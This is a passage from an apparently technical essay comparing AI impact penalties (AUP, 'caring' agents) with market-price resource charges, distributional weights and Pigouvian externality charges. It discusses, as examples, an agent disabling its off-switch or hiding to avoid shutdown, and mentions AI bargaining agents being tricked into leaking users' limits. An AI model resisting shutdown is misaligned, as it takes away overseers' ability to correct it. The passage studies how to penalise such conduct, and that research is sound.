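If an agent's resource use takes a small bundle zᵢ away from person i, that person's attainable utility falls by about μᵢ(p·zᵢ). Dividing each loss by the person's own μᵢ and adding up gives the resource charge:

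Σᵢ (fall in person i's attainable utility) / μᵢ ≈ p·z

Like the AUP penalty, the price is a sum of changes in attainable utility, divided by something to make the changes comparable. But AUP adds up changes in one agent's prospects for many made-up goals, while the price adds up changes in many people's prospects for the goals they actually have.

The student with $1,000 to spend on machine-hours and meals has a μ of 0.002, so losing $20 worth of hours lowers the student's wellbeing by 0.04. A surgeon with the same tastes and $10,000 has a μ of 0.0002, so the same loss would lower the surgeon's wellbeing by 0.004. Dividing each drop in wellbeing by that person's μ gives $20 in both cases.

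An event has objective impact if it changes the prospects of agents with almost any goal, and value impact if it matters only to agents with particular goals. A citywide blackout is mostly objective impact. Losing the last recording of an obscure singer is mostly value impact, since it affects mainly a few admirers. A measure that uses randomly generated goals should register the blackout, because an agent without electricity does worse at most things, but it will probably give the recording very little weight. Prices can reflect both kinds of impact. Electricity has a price because nearly everyone bids for it, and the recording may sell for $5,000 because two collectors badly want it.

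### What the agent's own abilities leave out

AUP uses what the agent can attain as a proxy for what everyone else can attain. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring what humanity can attain, but rejects this as complicated and reports that measuring the agent's own abilities leads to better behaviour. The proxy works when the agent and other people depend on the same things. For example, if a robot wrecks a factory's equipment, both the robot and the workers lose the use of it.

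Attainable utility preservation (AUP) works badly when an action affects the agent and other people differently. Suppose a robot locks a shared storeroom and keeps the only key. Its colleagues can't get in, but the AUP penalty is close to zero because the robot can still enter at any time and its own attainable utilities barely change. If the storeroom had a rental price, the robot would be charged for every hour it kept the others out.

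AUP penalises gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, because an agent that expects people to shut it down can raise its prospects for nearly every goal by hiding from them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The disadvantage is that AUP also penalises harmless improvements, such as when a robot repairs a broken crane and can then do more than before. A resource charge is based on the parts and electricity used in the repair, not on what the robot gains.

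Doing nothing is a poor baseline for some jobs. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. AUP's estimates of delayed effects can also be wrong, because AUP simulates the agent taking one action and then standing idle. The estimate for a robot's jump, for example, cannot include the landing. The resource charge needs no such simulation, but it needs a price for each thing the agent uses, whereas AUP needs only a list of goals and enough experience to learn how well the agent could achieve them.

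### Four actions under both measures

A made-up example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose the weather laboratory's agent has 1,000 machine-hours in its account and ten auxiliary goals, each scored from 0 to 1. If it does nothing now, it could reach 0.5 on every goal, and this score is proportional to the hours in the account. Two of the goals also require a vase in the laboratory to be intact. In the off-switch case, people are about to switch the agent off, so it would reach 0 on every goal if it did nothing. The AUP column gives the average change across the ten goals, before weighting by λ.

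| Action | Resource charge | AUP penalty | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using 100 machine-hours at $2 each | $200 | 0.05 | They lose uses worth about $200 |
| Breaking a vase worth $30 to its owner | $0 | 0.10 | The owner loses $30 |
| Disabling the off-switch | About $0 | 0.50 | They lose control of the agent |
| Selling forecasts for $500, using 5 machine-hours | $10 | 0.12 | They lose uses worth about $10, and the customers gain |

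For the machine-hours, the charge is a better measure of the effect on other people than the AUP penalty. The penalty arises only because the agent's account shrinks from 1,000 hours to 900. If the laboratory topped up the account automatically, the agent's prospects would stay the same and the penalty would drop to about zero, but the hospital would still get its scans late.

AUP handles the vase better than the resource charge does, because breaking the vase permanently rules out two goals. The resource charge leaves out the damage unless the designer has listed the vase as something the agent can use up. But AUP does not measure what the vase is worth. It would give 0.10 for both a $30 vase and a $3 million one if the same two goals depended on them.

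Disabling the off-switch is the clearest case for AUP. It takes a few seconds of electricity, and no market sells the ability to stop this particular machine, so the agent is charged almost nothing. AUP gives it the largest penalty in the table, ten times the penalty for the machine-hours, provided the agent looks far enough ahead to compare its situation with one in which people have switched it off.

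The customers bought the forecasts voluntarily and presumably came out ahead, but AUP still penalises the sale because the $500 would buy another 250 machine-hours, which would help with every goal on the list. That penalty seems too harsh for $500 but quite sensible for $500 million, since an agent with that much money could do a lot of damage later. By contrast, a resource charge applies only when the agent spends the money, and a designer would have to decide whether earnings should offset spending.

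Since each measure catches things the other misses, a designer could subtract both. The vase and the off-switch would then count mainly through AUP, and the machine-hours mainly through their price.

### Penalties built on other people's prospects

Some researchers have kept the idea of attainable utility but applied it to other people directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, have the agent estimate how well others will be able to do in the situation it leaves behind:

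objective = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected value of the final situation to others

The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero the agent is selfish, and as α₂ grows it gives up more for others. The agent doesn't have to know exactly who the others are, because it averages over a range of value functions they might have. (A value function gives the total reward someone can expect from a given situation onward.)

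One experiment used a variant in which the first agent shares in the second agent's reward while both work. Each agent had to build a box in a factory that had a single key. If the first agent left with the key, it scored −24 and the second, unable to finish, scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1, to −25, and raised the second's by 90, to −33. The first agent therefore returned the key once α₂, the weight on the second agent's reward, exceeded 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second go first, and then the first scored −33 and the second −25. When the key was returned, the total was −58 whichever agent went first.

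A rent on the key could have had the same effect. Any rent above 1 point would have given a selfish agent a reason to return it, and the second agent would have gained from paying anything up to 90 points. But a rent requires someone to own the key and charge for it, while the caring agent would return it even if nobody owned it.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that counts only losses. It penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for leaving them better off. In a world where several other agents wanted to play with a doll, the ordinary version led the agent to move the doll closer to most of them. With the losses-only version, the agent left the doll alone, because moving it would have put it further from one of them. The losses-only version is closer to a resource charge, which also gives no credit for helping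 others.

Different agents may measure their rewards on very different scales, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues accept that it is difficult to set the caring coefficients to correct for this. In one of their examples, an agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. With a badly chosen caring coefficient of 10 for that agent, the acting agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer route.

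Using market prices is one way to solve this problem, though not necessarily a fair one. Dividing each person's loss by μᵢ is the same as giving that person a caring coefficient of 1/μᵢ. People reveal the information needed for this calculation when they buy and sell, so the designer doesn't have to choose a coefficient for each of them.

*Be Considerate* leaves open where the value functions come from. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agent learn them from its own experience. As in AUP, the agent learns how well it could achieve a set of random goals, but the penalty applies only when that ability falls. The agent then applies the same estimates to another person's location, as if it were there itself, and earns a reward for improving that person's prospects.

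They tested this in a grid based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square and lost 0.01 for each step, and its reward did not depend on vats or people. In a level where an empty vat stood in the way, an ordinary learner smashed it almost every time, while the complete method left 99.2% of the vats intact. With a person inside the vat, an agent that had only the side-effect penalty rescued the person 0.3% of the time. Adding the reward for improving the other person's prospects raised this to 99.8%.

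An agent with only the side-effect penalty leaves the person in the vat, because smashing the vat is irreversible and rescuing somebody else does not improve the agent's own prospects. But the complete method works partly because the agent can fall into a vat itself and learn how bad that is. It would not learn in the same way that a person is allergic to peanuts. A price does not require the agent to imagine itself in another person's position, because people with allergies decide for themselves what to buy.

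In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), the agent also judges an action by its consequences for the person it affects. People in a simulated world ask the agent for water. Poisoning somebody gets a grade of 0, missing a request's deadline gets 0.2, and an action that causes no harm now or later gets 1. Whenever at least one action reaches 0.5, the agent may choose only among those that do. This rule is a veto, so a larger task reward cannot override it. If the agent's reward is instead reduced by λ(p·z), a large enough task reward can outweigh the charge.

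### Which effects are bad

Lindner and colleagues object that a penalty on the size of an impact can't work well unless it also reflects which effects are bad. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant, earning more reward the more it produces and a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a small amount of toxic waste and another releases a large amount of oxygen, the penalty favours the toxic one. No value of the penalty's weight, λ, corrects this, because a high λ closes the plant and a lower one lets it run on the toxic reaction. The same kind of penalty would also discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost, because that changes the world too.

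AUP can avoid the mistake if its auxiliary goals include something like a clean river, since toxic waste would make that goal harder to reach and oxygen would not. The designers would then have to choose goals that represent what people care about, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an open problem. Choosing those goals is also a large part of the work that an impact penalty was supposed to save.

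Prices already contain some of this information. If one reaction needs a rare metal that hospitals also want, the metal will be expensive, and a charge based on its price will favour the other reaction. Material prices don't cover waste, because the plant doesn't buy it. Suppose the toxic reaction releases 10 kilograms of waste and costs $300 in materials, while the clean one releases 30 kilograms of oxygen and costs $320. If the charge covers only materials, the toxic reaction is $20 cheaper. A fee of $5 per kilogram of toxic waste would add $50 to its cost and make the clean one cheaper. But somebody has to know that the waste is toxic and set the fee.

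## Whose losses a price counts

A university cluster gives each user one free machine-hour a week, and a weather laboratory's agent needs one of those hours. The operator asks two users how much they would pay to keep theirs. A surgeon bids $50 and a student bids $40. If the operator charges the agent what the displaced user bid, the agent takes the student's hour because it is $10 cheaper than the surgeon's.

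Suppose that μ, the marginal utility of money, is 1 unit of wellbeing per dollar for the surgeon and 4 for the student. Losing the hour would cost the surgeon 50 × 1 = 50 units and the student 40 × 4 = 160. The charge has steered the agent toward a loss more than three times as large. (If the student had been about to rent the hour instead of already holding it, they would at least have kept their money.)

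When people lose a bundle of goods and nobody pays them for it, their total wellbeing falls by

Σᵢ μᵢ(p·zᵢ) = μ̄(p·z)

where μ̄ is the average μ of the people who lose, weighted by how much each of them loses. If μ̄ were the same for everything an agent might use, λ could absorb it and the charge would still rank the agent's options correctly. But poorer people buy much of the world's rice and very little of its champagne. Taking $1,000 of rice from the people who would have eaten it probably does far more harm than taking $1,000 of champagne, and the charge is $1,000 in both cases.

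Bids alone don't reveal μ, because a high bid can come from either a high income or a strong need for the good. In the model in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024), buyers differ in both taste and income, and a planner can observe only how much each buyer is willing to pay, which depends on both. Suppose wellbeing is the natural logarithm of money plus 0.1 for having the good. A student with $1,000 would pay up to $95 for it, and a surgeon with $10,000 would pay up to $952, although they want it equally. If the good instead added 0.5 to the student's wellbeing and 0.01 to the surgeon's, the student would pay up to $393 and the surgeon up to $100.

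### The compensation defence

Economists often use a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks to defend adding up dollars. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they pay.

The defence is strongest when someone actually compensates the person displaced. If the laboratory takes the student's hour and pays $45 for it, the student is $5 better off than if they had kept the hour. Compensating the surgeon would have cost at least $50, so the laboratory also saves at least $5. In this case, the lower bid does identify the better person to displace.

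The test has some appeal even without payment. It doesn't require comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, which nobody can observe. A government can redistribute income through taxes, so perhaps an agent that rents computers should leave redistribution to the government. And if an agent makes thousands of small decisions that all pass the test, most people may lose from some of them, gain from others, and end up ahead.

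The resource charge is only a number subtracted from the agent's reward, and the student receives none of it. The losses also don't have to even out over time. The student bids low this week because they are poor, and they will probably be poor next week too, so the agent keeps displacing them. The tax system might compensate the student, but they may live in a country whose government taxes neither the laboratory nor the surgeon.

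The test also has a logical problem, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky pointed out. A large change alters who is rich, and so what people can afford to pay. The test can therefore approve a change and, once it has happened, approve reversing it.

For an agent that makes small purchases among people with similar incomes, I would say none of this matters much.

 It matters a great deal for one that repeatedly outbids poor people for food or housing.

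### Weighting the losses

One repair is to multiply each person's loss by a weight that is larger for poorer people. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, gives a formula for this:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The incomes are adjusted for household size. The exponent, estimated from international evidence, is the rate at which the value of extra money falls as income rises. A group with half the median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. If the student and the surgeon belong to those groups, displacing the student costs the agent about $98 and displacing the surgeon about $20, so the agent takes the surgeon's hour.

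The exponent is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* uses 1.0 for nearly the same quantity and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. As the exponent rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the poorer group's weight rises from 2 to 2.83. The UK government requires officials to show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget adopted a similar formula in 2023. It withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that applying the American weights to property losses could be very inefficient.

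This could happen on the cluster. With the British weights, displacing a surgeon who bids $200 has a weighted cost of only $81, and the agent would do it to spare the student who bids $40. But the surgeon could have paid the student $100 for the student's hour, and both would have preferred that. Weights do the most good when nobody was going to pay, but they waste value when people could have traded or paid compensation, as in this case.

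Choosing weights is also an ethical decision, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), which estimates weights from a UK survey, compares moving 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 of its scale with moving 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The survey's median weights are 100 for the first move and 50 for the second, so the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000, although the second helps more people. Aversion to inequality was somewhat stronger in households with incomes above £60,000 than in those below £20,000, so support for such weights did not come mainly from people who stood to gain.

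The biggest drawback of weighting a resource charge is that the designer has to know who goes without, whereas unweighted prices require only a meter and a price list. A rough weight for each type of good, higher for rice than for champagne, would provide some of the benefit of weighting without this information.

Another option is to equalise the bidders' budgets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers auctions as a way to share resources fairly among AI agents. If the cluster gave every user 100 tokens a month and took bids only in tokens, the surgeon's salary would no longer help in the bidding. The price in tokens would then reflect how much users need the machines compared with the other things tokens can buy.

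### What people would accept

So far, the value of the student's hour has been the most the student would pay to keep it. The least the student would accept to give it up, which economists call willingness to accept, might be different. For most things sold in shops the two amounts should be close, because nobody needs to be paid $50 for an item they can replace for $5.

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap between the two can be anything from zero to infinity, depending on how easily other goods can substitute for the one lost. The student in the earlier example divided $1,000 equally between machine-hours and meals, and had wellbeing equal to the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the student loses some hours and can't buy any back, so only meals can make up for them.

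| Hours lost | Value at the market price | Most the student would pay to keep them | Least the student would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | $20 | $20.83 |
| 125 | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| 225 | $450 | $450 | $4,500 |
| 250 | $500 | $500 | No sum is enough |

The student's willingness to pay cannot exceed the $500 they have for meals, but their willingness to accept has no such limit. A payment of $450 would fully compensate the student for losing 225 hours if they could still buy hours at $2 each.

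In *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1994), Shogren, Shin and colleagues tested Hanemann's result with 142 students in repeated auctions. Some bid to swap a small sweet for a full-size candy bar, and others named a price for the reverse swap. In the first round, the average buyer offered 40 cents and the average seller wanted 51. By the third round, the averages were 40 and 39 cents, close to the difference between the two sweets' shop prices.

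The same students then bid on a safer lunch. One meal carried the usual risk of food poisoning, the other had passed strict screening, and everyone had to eat their meal before leaving. Even with twenty rounds of practice, buyers in the group told about the bacterium *Campylobacter* offered an average of 86 cents for the safer meal in the last rounds, while sellers wanted $3.03 to give it up.

Substitution probably isn't the whole explanation. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, drew on 45 studies in which willingness to accept averaged about seven times willingness to pay. They used a formula from the economist Robert Sugden:

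extra willingness to pay per extra dollar of income ≈ 1 − (willingness to pay ÷ willingness to accept)

The formula fits the student who loses 225 hours. At a ratio of ten to one, the student would put 90 cents of each extra dollar toward keeping the hours, which is believable because they are nearly half of everything the student has. But people asked about a coffee mug can show a ratio of three to one. The formula implies that someone who won $100 would be willing to spend $67 more on the mug. Horowitz and McConnell conclude that the standard theory can't explain gaps this large. Many psychologists think people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it.

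Under either explanation, a market price can be far below what a person would demand to give up something irreplaceable. The gap should be small for electricity and rented computing time, because one unit is as good as another.

The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up also means that the two halves of the Kaldor–Hicks test can conflict. Suppose a laboratory would gain $350,000 from building on the site of a family's house. The family would want $420,000 to leave, but if they didn't own the house they could pay at most $200,000 for it. The house should stay if the test is whether the laboratory could compensate the family out of its gain, but the laboratory should have the site if the test is whether the family could pay it enough to give up the project. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*,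 argues that when some people gain and others lose, it is more useful to ask directly whether the benefits justify the harm than to argue over which measure is correct.

### Buying and taking

If the laboratory needs the family's consent to buy the house, it has to offer at least $420,000. The house is worth only $350,000 to the laboratory, so the family stays and nobody is worse off. If the laboratory can take the house without consent by paying the market price of $300,000, it gains $50,000 and the family loses $120,000.

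Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave these two arrangements their names in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must get the owner's consent at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent if they pay a value that somebody else, usually a court, has set. (Inalienability means that the owner may not sell at all, as with votes.)

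A resource charge on its own resembles a liability rule, with the market price replacing the damages a court would set. An agent that maximises reward minus λ(p·z) will take the house whenever the site is worth more to it than the charge. The charge is worse than a liability rule in one way, because the family gets no money unless the laboratory pays them separately. It therefore needs to be combined with a property rule under which the agent may use only what its owner already has or what somebody has agreed to sell.

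Market value systematically understates what a house is worth to an owner who hasn't sold. Anyone who valued their house at less than the market price would have had a reason to sell, so those who stay mostly value theirs at more. A user who loses machine-hours can rent others for about the same price. A family that loses a $300,000 house can also buy another at that price, but it won't replace the home where their children grew up.

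Governments can force owners to sell land for roads and other public projects, and many have decided that market value is not enough compensation. England adds a home loss payment of 10% of the value, up to a limit, for owners who lose the house they live in. After a 2005 US Supreme Court decision let a Connecticut city take homes for private redevelopment, Michigan raised the minimum for a person's main home to 125% of market value, and Indiana set 150% for owner-occupied homes. Legislators chose these figures without measuring what each owner would have accepted, so the percentages are evidence that market value understates owners' losses, but they don't show by how much.

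Owners don't always get even the market price. Patricia Munch's *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (1976), a study of urban renewal in Chicago, found that owners of expensive properties tended to receive more than market value and owners of cheap ones less. If the owners of cheap properties were also poorer, the underpayment fell on people with a high μ.

Liability rules can still be useful when a project needs the consent of many owners. If a railway needs land from 50 owners in a row, each can hold out for most of the railway's profit, and the line may never be built. Calabresi and Melamed used this problem to argue for letting a public body take land at a set price. It seems a good reason to give that power to an accountable government, but not to a laboratory's agent.

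Consent also protects only the person who gives it. A landlord who sells a building to the laboratory gains, but the tenants may have to move, and nobody asked the people who hoped to rent there next year. A very poor seller may accept a low price because every alternative is worse. The sale leaves that seller better off, but that doesn't make the price a good measure of what they gave up.

### People and animals who place no bids

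A person with no money bids nothing, however badly they need the thing. Neither can someone without a bank account bid for computing time from a company that takes only cards. If the agent buys grain that such a person would have eaten, the price reflects only the bids of people who could pay. Weighting the bids doesn't fix this, because a bid of zero is still zero after weighting. The designer would have to estimate what the person would have bid with an ordinary income.

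Future people can't bid either, but owners sometimes bid for them indirectly. If an oil company expects high prices in 20 years, it can leave oil in the ground, which raises the price today. This works less well over longer periods. At an interest rate of 5%, an owner would give up only $7.60 today for a sale worth $1,000 in a century.

Official guidance discounts the distant future less, but still discounts it. HM Treasury discounts by 0.5% a year for impatience and 1% for the risk of catastrophe, which together reduce the present value of $1,000 a century from now to about $226. It discounts further if people are likely to be richer by then. This last step uses the same reasoning as distributional weights, because an extra dollar benefits a richer person less, whenever they live.

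A market price reflects animals' losses only if people bid to prevent them. If an agent rents a meadow and drains it, the rent reflects what a farmer would have earned from the hay. The frogs' loss affects the rent only if somebody who cares about frogs also bids for the meadow, and that bid depends on the person's wealth and sympathy rather than on how much the frogs lose.

Prices cannot determine whose losses ought to count. Perrier makes this explicit by requiring an economic model to assign every AI system a status before trade begins. A system may be a tool, a delegate that chooses for somebody else, or a being whose own welfare counts, and Perrier does not claim that any current system belongs in the third group. An outcome can be efficient under one assignment and wasteful under another. The UK government also chooses whose welfare counts when it appraises a proposal, because it includes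 only the value to UK residents.

### When software does the bidding

AI agents could bring some absent people into the market. Someone without time to compare 200 suppliers can have software do it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to interpret. Software can also misjudge what its user wants, as the assistant in the earlier example did when it bid $40 for an hour the student valued at $5.

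Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, separate two effects of the mistakes an AI agent makes when buying for a user. The user gets a worse bundle of goods at given prices. If the mistakes also move prices, then prices no longer reflect how much people want one good relative to another. The second effect disappears if each buyer is too small to affect the price and the mistakes are independent and average to zero.

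The price was $40 in the earlier market with 60 machine-hours. Suppose software does all the bidding and makes small random errors. About as many bids rise past $40 as fall below it, so the price stays near $40, although some hours go to the wrong people. If every bid is instead $10 too high, the same users get the hours but the price is $50, and the agent pays $10 more than anybody loses.

Experiments suggest that AI shoppers often make the same errors. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared how people and four families of AI models choose between products. A persuasive nudge shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, and a product's position on the page shifted them by 4. Some of the models' choices shifted by more than 90 points. Millions of buyers using a few similar models could therefore all be biased in the same direction.

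Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed models two matched products, added a sales phrase to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, models chose the product with the added phrase at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of phrasing. The price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the phrasing, so one sentence could be worth as much as $21 to a seller of $100 headphones. The main model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current shopping models.

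Sellers have a reason to look for such phrases, and software can find them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI seller used data on competitors' sales to rewrite its product descriptions without changing the products. Their market share among AI shoppers rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points.

Negotiated prices also depend on which software does the bargaining. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had models run a simulated business and bargain with suppliers. The best bargainer, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81% of the available range, and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, kept 60%. With $100 to bargain over, that is a difference of about $21 for the same goods. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), models that bargained for a user represented that user faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based program. Attempts to trick an agent into revealing a private fact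 or its user's limit succeeded 2% to 56% of the time, depending on the model, and a seller who learns the limit can charge that full amount.

Perrier derives a bound on the harm a single delegate can do to its user. If the delegate's valuation of every affordable option is within $3 of the user's own, the user loses at most $6, because the delegate might overrate its choice by $3 and underrate the best option by $3. The errors can accumulate when one delegate instructs another. The bound assumes that the user's wants are fixed, but a seller's software might change them. A bid could then match what the user wants today and still be a poor measure of what is good for them.

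Hadfield and Koh also describe a more extreme possibility, from a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If some machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others, they take over production until human consumption falls to zero. A machine-hour could still have a price, but the price would reflect its value for making more machines.

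## Harms that the price of an input leaves out

A match costs about a cent. An agent pays the same resource charge whether it strikes the match over a stove or in a hayloft, because the price covers only the wood, chemicals and labour that went into the match. The charge, p·z, is still one cent if the fire destroys the hayloft and a $400,000 house.

The fire, like the damage from a cyberattack, is an externality, meaning an effect on other people that does not pass through prices and that nobody pays for. Some of the harm from an input can happen before the agent uses it. A power station emits the same smoke whatever the agent does with its machine-hours, so a designer can add the harm from that smoke to the price list. The harm from a fire or a cyberattack depends on what the agent does, so no single figure per match or machine-hour would be right.

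### Adding the harm to the price

Suppose the weather laboratory runs its agent on a diesel generator next to a laundry, and the soot settles on the drying sheets. The x-th hour of running each day is worth 20 − x dollars to the laboratory, and each hour costs $4 in fuel and wear. The x-th hour also does x dollars of damage to the laundry, because soot gets harder to wash out as it builds up. An agent that pays only the $4 runs for 16 hours. The sixteenth hour is worth $4 to the laboratory, just enough to cover the fuel and wear, and does $16 of damage to the laundry.

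Let B(q) be the benefit of q hours, p the price of an hour and H(q) the harm to other people. An agent that pays only the price stops when the benefit of one more hour, B′(q), has fallen to p. But the benefit minus everyone's costs, B(q) − pq − H(q), is highest when

B′(q) = p + H′(q)

If the designer charges the agent the price plus the marginal harm, H′(q), measured at the best quantity, the agent will stop at that point. This is a Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. In the example, 20 − x equals 4 + x at 8 hours, where the marginal harm is $8, so the charge is $12 an hour. Cutting the run from 16 hours to 8 costs the laboratory $32 in net benefit and saves the laundry $96.

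The designer needs to know the harm at 8 hours, but the generator currently runs for 16. If the designer measured today's marginal harm of $16 and added it, the charge would rise to $20 and the agent would not run the generator at all. The designer would then measure again, find no soot, and remove the addition, and the agent would go back to 16 hours. Changing the charge in small steps avoids this.

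### Bargaining instead of charging

Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm of this sort is reciprocal. The soot hurts the laundry, but stopping the generator hurts the laboratory, and there would be no damage if the laundry were somewhere else. Coase thought the useful question was which harm is cheaper to avoid. If a filter costing $20 a day would keep all the soot out of the laundry, it is best to fit the filter and run the generator for 16 hours. The two businesses then gain a total of $108 a day, compared with $64 if the generator stops after 8 hours and the laundry has no filter. A designer who looks only at the generator would miss the option of fitting a filter at the laundry.

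Coase also argued that the two owners could reach the best arrangement without any charge, provided that the law is clear about who has which right and that bargaining costs little. Suppose there is no filter. If the laboratory has the right to run its generator, the laundry will pay up to $96 a day for it to stop after 8 hours, and the laboratory will accept anything above $32. If the laundry has the right to clean air, the laboratory will pay up to $96 for permission to run the first 8 hours, and the laundry will accept anything above $32. The generator runs for 8 hours in both cases, and the law affects only who pays. (This assumes that people would accept about as much as they would pay, which is not true of a family home.)

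Two neighbours can realistically strike such a bargain, but a power station and the hundreds of thousands of people who breathe its smoke cannot. Few of those people know which chimney the smoke came from, and each would gain by letting the others pay for cleaner air. People who are not yet born cannot bargain over carbon dioxide at all. Nor does a barn owner negotiate in advance with every stranger who might one day strike a match in the hayloft. In these cases a charge, a rule or a court has to deal with the harm.

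### How far prices fall short

The best-known attempt to measure the gap across a whole economy is Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus's *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011). They began with a model of all American air pollution in 2002, which tracks pollutants from each source as they drift and react in the air, calculates how much people in each county breathe in, and puts a money value on the resulting deaths and illness and on damage to crops, forests, buildings and views. They then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran the model again. The increase in total damage is the marginal harm of that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources, multiplied each result by the tons emitted, and added up the damage by industry.

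To show the scale of the damage, they compared it with each industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus the value of what it buys from other industries.

| Industry | Damage per year | Damage per dollar of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | $4.9 billion | $6.72 |
| Oil-fired power | $1.8 billion | $5.13 |
| Sewage treatment | $2.1 billion | $4.69 |
| Coal-fired power | $53.4 billion | $2.20 |
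| Livestock | $14.8 billion | $0.56 |
| Crops | $15.3 billion | $0.34 |
| Road haulage | $9.2 billion | $0.10 |

"Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy" (2011) estimated that air pollution from US industries did $184 billion of damage a year, not counting carbon dioxide. Seven industries did more damage than they added in value, while the damage from finance and education rounded to zero. Coal-fired power did 2.8 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, when households paid an average of 8.4 cents for electricity. Early deaths made up about 94% of that damage.

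The results therefore depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. The main estimates start from $6 million per death and assign less to the deaths of older people, who lose fewer years. Starting from $2 million instead lowers the figure for coal from $2.20 to $0.78 per dollar of value added, while using $6 million for people of all ages raises it to $5.63. The ranking of industries hardly changes, so these estimates are a better guide to which inputs need a surcharge than to how large it should be.

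The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study points out that a figure above one dollar does not mean the country should close the industry. If coal plants had to pay for the damage, they would fit better equipment, raise their prices and sell less, and the damage would fall. Sewage works, by contrast, probably show a small value added because their fees don't reflect the full value of clean water.

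Prices have come closer to full costs since then, at least for air pollution. Stanford University's *How much does air pollution cost us* describes a later study that put the damage at $790 billion in 2014, about 5% of national output and 20% less than in 2008. Damage from power and other utilities fell by more than half in those six years, and agriculture became the most harmful sector. The increase from the earlier estimate of $184 billion probably reflects different methods rather than dirtier air, since *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* finds that air pollution damage fell from roughly 30% of output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. Because the damage changes over time, a designer who adds it to a price list has to keep the list up to date.

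The most relevant figures for an AI agent come from *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026). Muller estimated the electricity use of about 2,800 data centres, applied the average emissions of the power plants in each region, and put a dollar value on the resulting harm. The data centres used about 250 million megawatt-hours in 2025, between 5% and 6% of American electricity, and caused about $25 billion of damage, four-fifths of it from greenhouse gases. The last column of the table adds this harm to the price.

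| State | Price per megawatt-hour | Harm per megawatt-hour | Price plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $86 | $89 | $175 |
| Nebraska | $88 | $140 | $228 |
| Virginia | $95 | $92 | $187 |
| Oregon | $106 | $66 | $172 |
| Iowa | $110 | $152 | $262 |
| All states | $134 | $101 | $235 |

An agent that could run its job in Nebraska or Oregon would choose Nebraska if it were charged market prices, because electricity there costs $18 less per megawatt-hour. But each megawatt-hour used there does $74 more damage, so the agent would choose Oregon if the charge included that harm.

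These figures are rough. Most of the estimated harm depends on valuing carbon dioxide at about $190 per ton, and at about $50 the national average drops to around $40 per megawatt-hour. Muller uses each region's average emissions, whereas a Pigouvian charge should be based on the emissions of whichever plant produces the extra unit. The estimates also do not subtract what generators already pay for pollution permits, so a designer who adds the estimates to the market price may count some harm twice.

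The damage may be small compared with the benefits. Muller calculates that if AI causes 15% of the damage and adds 0.5% to national output, its share of the damage equals 2.4% of the gain. The 15% figure comes from a 2025 report and is probably out of date, and the calculation covers only the harm from producing the electricity.

### A tax that software learns

Muller's approach needs a model of every chimney. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, tried to have software learn the charges instead. They worked with reinforcement-learning agents, which discover by trial and error which actions earn reward. Their measure of the harm an agent does is

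harm from agent i = Q(everyone acts for the best) − Q(agent i acts as it does, the others act for the best)

where Q is the total reward that all the agents together collect from then on.

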